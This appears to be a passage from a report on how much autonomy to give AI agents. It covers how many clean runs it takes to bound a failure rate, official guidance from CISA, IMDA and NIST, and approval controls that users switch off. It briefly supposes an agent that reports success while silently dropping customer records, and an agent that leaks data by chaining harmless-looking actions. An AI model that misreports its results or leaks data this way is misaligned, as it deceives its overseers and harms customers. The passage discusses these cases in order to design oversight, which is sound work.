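As with errors per step, an agent that fails in a fraction p of its runs, independently each time, completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a company needs enough clean runs that a rate of p would produce such a record no more than 5% of the time:

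(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. It takes about 300 clean runs to show that failures are rarer than one in 100, and about 3,000 for one in 1,000. If one run fails, the company needs about 4.7/p runs in total.

Letting the agent restart test servers alone is worthwhile if fewer than about one in six restarts fail, and about 18 restarts without a failure are enough evidence of that. Letting it run the unprotected migration alone is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 6,000 fail, which would take about 18,000 migrations without a failure to establish. A company that does 50 migrations a year would need about 360 years.

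It is usually easier, then, to limit the damage from a rare disaster than to prove that it is unlikely. With the tested backup, the migration breaks even at a disaster rate of about one in 280, ignoring the small chance that the backup fails. Showing that the rate is no higher than that takes roughly 830 clean runs, which engineers could collect by rehearsing on copies of the database.

These figures assume that the test runs resemble future work. Repeating one easy migration 830 times is weak evidence that an agent can handle a difficult one, so IMDA advises testing agents repeatedly and on varied data to find rare behaviour. The figures also assume that someone has checked the result of every run counted as clean. Otherwise, if the agent drops one customer in 10,000 but reports success, the company will record a clean run.

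After a model update, an agent's earlier runs count for less, because they are evidence about the old model's choices. A newer model may be better on average and still make a mistake that the old one never made. Evidence about the rest of the system still applies, such as evidence that the backup restores and that the server blocks deletions the credential does not allow.

Some evidence about the agent's behaviour probably also carries over to the new model. In the incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt, the damage varied far more with the situation than with the choice of model. A reasonable compromise is to give the new model the recorded requests from earlier shadow runs, compare its proposals with the old model's, and move it down a level until it has its own record. Changes to the agent's instructions or tools should be handled the same way.

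Frequent model updates make it nearly impossible to prove directly that an agent is reliable at a rare task. If a company does 50 migrations a year and changes models every six months, each model completes about 25. Even if all 25 succeed, the company can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 12%.

### What official guidance asks for

The cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give the strictest advice, in joint guidance announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026). They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access.

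The agencies also recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve actions where an error would do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The organisation should increase the agent's autonomy in stages and reduce it after failures.

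This advice contains some tension, because an agent that does only low-risk work would never need approval to delete critical records. Perhaps the agencies expect some organisations to ignore the first recommendation, or want a safeguard in case a low-risk task leads to something worse. Read literally, the first recommendation would rule out using an agent for the customer database migration, even with a tested backup and a careful review.

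IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and updated it in May. The framework does not rule out any type of task. IMDA asks organisations to consider how much an agent can change, whether they can reverse the changes, how complex the task is and how freely the agent chooses its steps. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as accessing a database outside the agent's normal work. Requests for approval should be short and clear, and organisations should regularly audit whether their reviewers are still effective.

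IMDA accepts that some risk will remain and leaves each organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable. Neither IMDA nor the cyber security agencies set a numerical limit, so companies have to work out their own.

In February 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards, open protocols and research into agents' security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The standards may gain force indirectly, since the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects that they could influence what buyers require of their suppliers and how supervisors treat financial institutions.

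None of these documents is legally binding, but companies still have binding duties. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits, whether a person, a script or an agent created them. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, but it classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and not by whether a particular action is reversible. IMDA also advises companies to check how their contracts divide responsibility for an agent among the suppliers involved.

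### Controls that people avoid and losses that controls miss

One objection to strict levels is that people will find ways around them. Suppose a check stops 90% of harmful actions, but a third of users, who do a third of the risky work, turn it off. The check then stops only 60% of harmful actions overall. A lighter check that stops 75% would do better if everybody kept it on. This is a realistic concern because many Claude Code users already have rules that skip some approvals.

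Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro hated approving every command, but the company considered skipping permissions altogether too dangerous. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, told Vorwerck that he started building his own solution before auto mode existed. His prototype passed each action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and sent anything sensitive to a person.

The opposite objection is that light controls tend to fail to prevent the largest losses. A company can easily judge a control by the errors it sees every week, which will seldom include a disaster that happens once in 1,000 migrations. If the company relaxes its rules whenever a few months pass without a problem, it will eventually relax the rule that was preventing the disaster.

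Sorting actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. Reading customer records and sending a web request may each seem harmless, but an agent that does both can leak the records. Tallam therefore argues that permission should depend on what the agent has already done in the session. For example, an agent that has read confidential data might need approval to send any message outside the company, even if it normally wouldn't.

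Both objections apply mainly to controls that treat all actions alike. If an agent can take actions that do little damage without asking, people have less reason to switch off the checks and can give more attention to the actions that still need approval. For the few actions that could cause a disaster, the company can enforce the limit on the server, where users cannot turn it off.

Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed already work roughly this way. Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding, but engineers at Nuro block especially dangerous commands such as recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything inside it. Zhou reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.
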